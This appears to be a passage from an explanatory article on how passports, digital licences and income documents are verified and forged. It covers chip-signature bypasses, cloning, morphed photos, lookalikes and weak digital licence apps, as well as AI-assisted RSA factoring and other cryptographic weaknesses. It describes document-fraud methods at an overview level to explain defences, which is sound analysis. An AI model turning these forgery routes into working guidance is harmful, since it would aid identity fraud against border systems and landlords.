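Step 5, checking that a country vouches for the signing key, is the easiest to leave out, but without it the other steps can't show that the chip is genuine. In 2008 the Dutch researcher Jeroen van Beek made a chip in the name of Elvis Presley and signed it with his own key. A self-service machine at Amsterdam's airport read it and displayed the singer's photo. The signature matched the key on the chip, but the machine had not checked whether any country vouched for that key.

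Countries have been slow to fix this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the passport standard, runs a directory of certificates. Only about half of the agency's 193 members take part, though others exchange certificates directly. In 2018 two US senators complained that American border officers could read passport chips but lacked the software to verify the signatures, more than a decade after the United States began requiring visa-free visitors to carry passports with chips.

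A perfect copy of the chip passes all five steps, because the copy includes the signature. To detect copies, many passports use the same kind of check as bank cards. The reader sends a random number, and the chip returns a code made with a private key that a copier cannot read. Even without this defense, a cloned chip contains a photo of the original holder, so only someone who looks like the holder can use it.

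A forger can also avoid the chip check by destroying the chip, because a passport whose chip has failed is still a valid travel document. He then hopes that the officer accepts the page based on how it looks. A good officer will examine a passport with a dead chip more closely, but the dead chip doesn't prove forgery, because chips sometimes break on their own.

### Lookalikes, blended photos and real passports

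The signature proves that the state put this face and this name together, but not that the person at the desk has that face. In 2014 psychologists led by David White tested how well Australian passport officers could match photos to people standing in front of them. The officers accepted about 14 percent of the people whose photo showed somebody else, and experienced officers did no better than new ones.

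Frontex, the EU's border agency, has long predicted that better passports would lead more people to misuse genuine ones, for example by travelling on the passport of someone they resemble. That would be the same kind of displacement seen with cards, but it is hard to measure because border agencies can count only the lookalikes they catch. Since October 2025 the EU has been recording the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the bloc, which gives it a better way to find lookalikes. Someone who borrows a friend's passport after the friend has been recorded has to match the friend's fingerprints.

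A morph is a photo that blends two people's faces so that software matches it to both. The person with a clean record uses it to apply for a passport, the state signs the passport, and both people can use it. In 2018 a member of the German activist group Peng! obtained a real passport with a photo that blended her face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

The US standards agency, NIST, tests software that detects morphs. According to its 2025 guidelines, programs that examine a single photo can catch up to 100 percent of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine photos, if they were trained on the same morphing tool. With an unfamiliar tool, detection can fall well below 40 percent. Programs that compare the suspect photo with a fresh one taken at the border do better across tools, catching 72 to 90 percent. Comparison would work well at an automatic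 gate, but false alarms would be a problem. If one traveler in 10,000 carried a morph and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would stop about 100 innocent people for each person carrying a morph.

To keep morphed photos out of passports, Germany stopped accepting printed photos from applicants in May 2025. The passport office now takes the photo, or a registered photographer sends it over a secure connection. This costs far less than detecting morphs at every border.

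Checking a signature or a record does not help when the document was issued on a false application. In 2022 Dutch authorities turned away a man who had come to start an internship at the International Criminal Court, posing as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira. They identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer who had built his Brazilian identity over a decade. His papers were as genuine as the banknotes that Alves Reis ordered from the Bank of Portugal's printer. Intelligence work, rather than a document check, exposed him.

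### Licenses and wallets on a phone

A digital driving license puts the same kind of signature on a phone, with two improvements. The phone holds a private key and answers each reader with a fresh code, so copying the data to another phone does not work. The holder can also share one fact without the rest. Under the international standard that most American states use, the licensing agency signs a list of hashes, one for each item:

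hash = H(random number, name of item, value)

When a bar asks whether a customer is over 21, the phone sends that item, its random number and the signed list of hashes. The bar's reader recomputes one hash and finds it in the list. The bar learns nothing from the other hashes. Without the random numbers, it could work out the hidden items by guessing, since there are only so many birth dates to try.

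These checks protect a bar only if it has a reader. In 2022 Noah Farmer, a security researcher, showed that anyone could alter a digital license from the Australian state of New South Wales on their own phone. The app protected its data with a four-digit PIN, which a script could guess in minutes, and it did not compare what it displayed with the government's records. The state replied that police officers check the record themselves, but a bartender who glances at the screen is judging the license only by its look.

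By late 2025 the US Transportation Security Administration accepted digital IDs at more than 250 airports, but fewer than half the states issued them. A signed license does no more than a plastic one until states publish their keys and businesses buy or install readers.

The EU requires each of its 27 member states to offer at least one free identity wallet using the same technology by late December 2026. Banks and other businesses legally required to identify their customers must accept the wallets about a year later. People who choose to use a wallet will be able to store a signed identity credential in it, add others such as a license or a diploma, and decide which items to share.

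Many countries already had an app. Italy put driving licenses and health cards in its public-services app at the end of 2024, and France, Spain, Poland and Greece also have digital identity documents. Such an app meets the deadline only once the country has had it certified under the EU's rules. Germany scheduled the launch of its wallet for January 2, 2027, nine days after the deadline. Even if a country meets the deadline, the wallet won't be useful to a landlord until most applicants have one and his own software can read it.

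### Asking the bank or the employer

Most income documents carry no signature, so lenders have to check with the source. In Britain an applicant can choose their bank from a list, log in to the bank's own app and approve access. The bank then sends several months of transactions directly to the lender, without the applicant handling the file or the lender seeing the password. By July 2025 more than 15 million people and businesses in Britain used services built on this system.

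American lenders can request a borrower's tax transcripts from the Internal Revenue Service if the borrower signs a form. They can also look up a salary in The Work Number, a database that the credit bureau Equifax builds from employers' payroll records. Access to bank data is less settled. In October 2024 the US consumer finance regulator finished a rule that would have required banks to share data for free at a customer's request, but a year later a court blocked enforcement while the agency reconsidered the rule.

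Critics most often object on privacy grounds. A landlord who needs only an applicant's income may get three months of purchases, including medicines and donations. Central records can also leak. Thieves stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax in 2017. Weeks later, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that anyone with a person's Social Security number and birth date, both among the stolen data, could often look up that person's salary history in The Work Number.

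Digital ID wallets also raise a privacy concern. If every check contacts the issuer, the government learns which bars and clinics a person visits. In June 2025, a group of privacy organizations and security experts called on governments to build digital IDs that cannot "phone home" in this way. A digital signature avoids the problem because a verifier can check it without contacting anyone. But each signature is a unique number, so two shops that receive the same one can tell they served the same person. Issuers can prevent this by giving each phone a batch of single-use copies of the ID, each with its own signature, at some extra cost.

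Many people cannot use these systems. About 5.6 million American households had no bank account in 2023, and a cleaner who is paid in cash does not appear in any payroll database. When Britain moved from residence cards to an online immigration record, some people feared being stranded at an airport if the system failed to show their status. The Home Office twice extended the deadline for travelling on an expired card.

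Some landlords and lenders will therefore keep accepting paper, which leaves an opening for forgers. If an applicant can choose how to prove their income, a forger's chance of success is

p = the highest chance among the methods the verifier accepts

A landlord who gets bank data from 95 percent of applicants but accepts PDFs from the other 5 percent is as easy to fool as one who accepts PDFs from everyone, if forgers know to ask for the exception. A thief with a copied magnetic stripe and a forger with a dead passport chip rely on the same kind of exception. The landlord can reduce the risk by calling the employer of any applicant who sends a PDF.

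Cost is a large part of why these checks are used unevenly. A payroll lookup can cost tens of dollars, which is a small expense for a lender issuing a mortgage but a large one for a landlord screening thirty applicants for one apartment.

### Could someone forge the signature itself?

The security of a digital signature depends on the mathematics behind it. In RSA, a common type, the issuer picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to check a signature, but making one requires the primes. A forger who could work out the primes from the product could sign a fake passport in anyone's name.

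In September 2026 AI helped people factor larger RSA numbers than ever before. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, a size that *New RSA number factored* (Cook) equates to about 74 bits of security, or roughly 2^74 steps of work. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor an 896-bit number, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

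The work needed for larger keys grows roughly as

effort = exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. By this formula a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as Weis's number, or 900 GPU-years. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much, or a trillion GPU-years. The formula leaves out memory and several smaller corrections, but they don't change the conclusion. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's view that many organizations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys, and considers 2,048-bit keys still out of reach of ordinary computers. Hall (2026), writing about Lu's record, called such projects "more of a curiosity than a realistic threat", barring a breakthrough.

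Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) describes research from September on forging RSA signatures without factoring the key. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reports that in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made 1,024-bit signatures even easier to forge. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

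The passport standard recommends at least 2,048 bits for the keys that sign passports and 3,072 for a country's master key. It has allowed 1,024 bits for the key that protects a single chip against copying. At a dollar or two an hour for each GPU, 900 GPU-years would cost $8 million to $16 million. Even if the new methods cut that a hundredfold, few people would pay $80,000 to $160,000 to clone one passport with someone else's photo in it.

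A US government warning on December 2, 2026, could matter more. The National Security Agency and two other bodies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, and urged a faster move to "post-quantum" methods, which should resist both ordinary and quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They are withholding the details and say there is no immediate threat to the public.

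So outsiders have to guess which methods are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) notes that the NSA told organizations to look for most elliptic curves, a family of signature methods with shorter keys than RSA, but not for RSA. He infers from this indirect evidence that curves of the common 256-bit size are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe any method as broken, and that US national security systems are not supposed to be using the listed ones. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, is more pessimistic and advises people to assume that RSA is affected too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could settle the question are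 staying quiet.

If Valsorda is right, digital licenses are at more risk than most documents. Phones generally use 256-bit elliptic curves for the private key that prevents copying. Many licensing agencies also sign licenses with these curves, and some countries sign passports with them. Chip cards are at less risk because the code a card sends to its bank uses a shared secret key rather than RSA or elliptic curves.

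### Are the replacements safe?

The main replacements rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where certain short distances are hard to find. On November 30 Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice problems that would run on a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack takes far more work against the current US standards than older attacks that are already impractical. Breaking those standards with the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

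The result matters for how security grows. A lattice of this kind has k blocks of size n, and for a fixed k the attack takes roughly

n^(log n)

steps, ignoring constants. That grows much more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected as n increases. But the US standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, so the speedup does little against them. The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will reach the standards. It recommends moving to them anyway, at the highest security level that each use allows, together with a second method based on different mathematics.

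Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break lattice cryptography. NIST (2026), which wrote the standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them and told organizations to speed up the change.

### Documents that last ten years

Replacing a signature method is easy for a website and hard for a passport, because a state cannot update a chip in a traveler's pocket. A June 2026 order, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) summarizes, gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most valuable systems, with signatures due by the later date. If issuers everywhere switched at the end of 2031, readers would have to go on trusting the old signatures until the last old document expired:

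| Document | Typical life | Old signatures in use until |
|---|---|---|
| Passport | 10 years | 2041 |
| Payment card | 3 to 5 years | 2034 to 2036 |
| License or wallet credential on a phone | a few weeks | early 2032 |

If someone finds a weakness in an encryption method in 2035, spies can use it to read messages they recorded in 2026. A signature forged in 2035, however, is useful only if the systems checking it still accept the key, as passport readers will.

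Passport offices are supposed to replace their signing keys about every three months, so canceling one broken key would spoil the chip check for only a few months' worth of passports. Breaking the country's master key would be much worse, because the forger could then create his own signing keys. In either case, border officers could still check the watermark and the raised ink. They could also ask the issuing state whether it ever issued a passport with that number, name and photo, since a forged signature cannot add an entry to the state's records.

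Passports could also carry an old signature and a new one together, the kind of combination the review group recommends. This only works if every country's passport readers can check the new signature, and governments took years to start checking the old ones properly. American agencies are not well placed to lead. Kimery (2026), in *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*, reports that the congressional watchdog examined 24 major agencies in October and found them unprepared.
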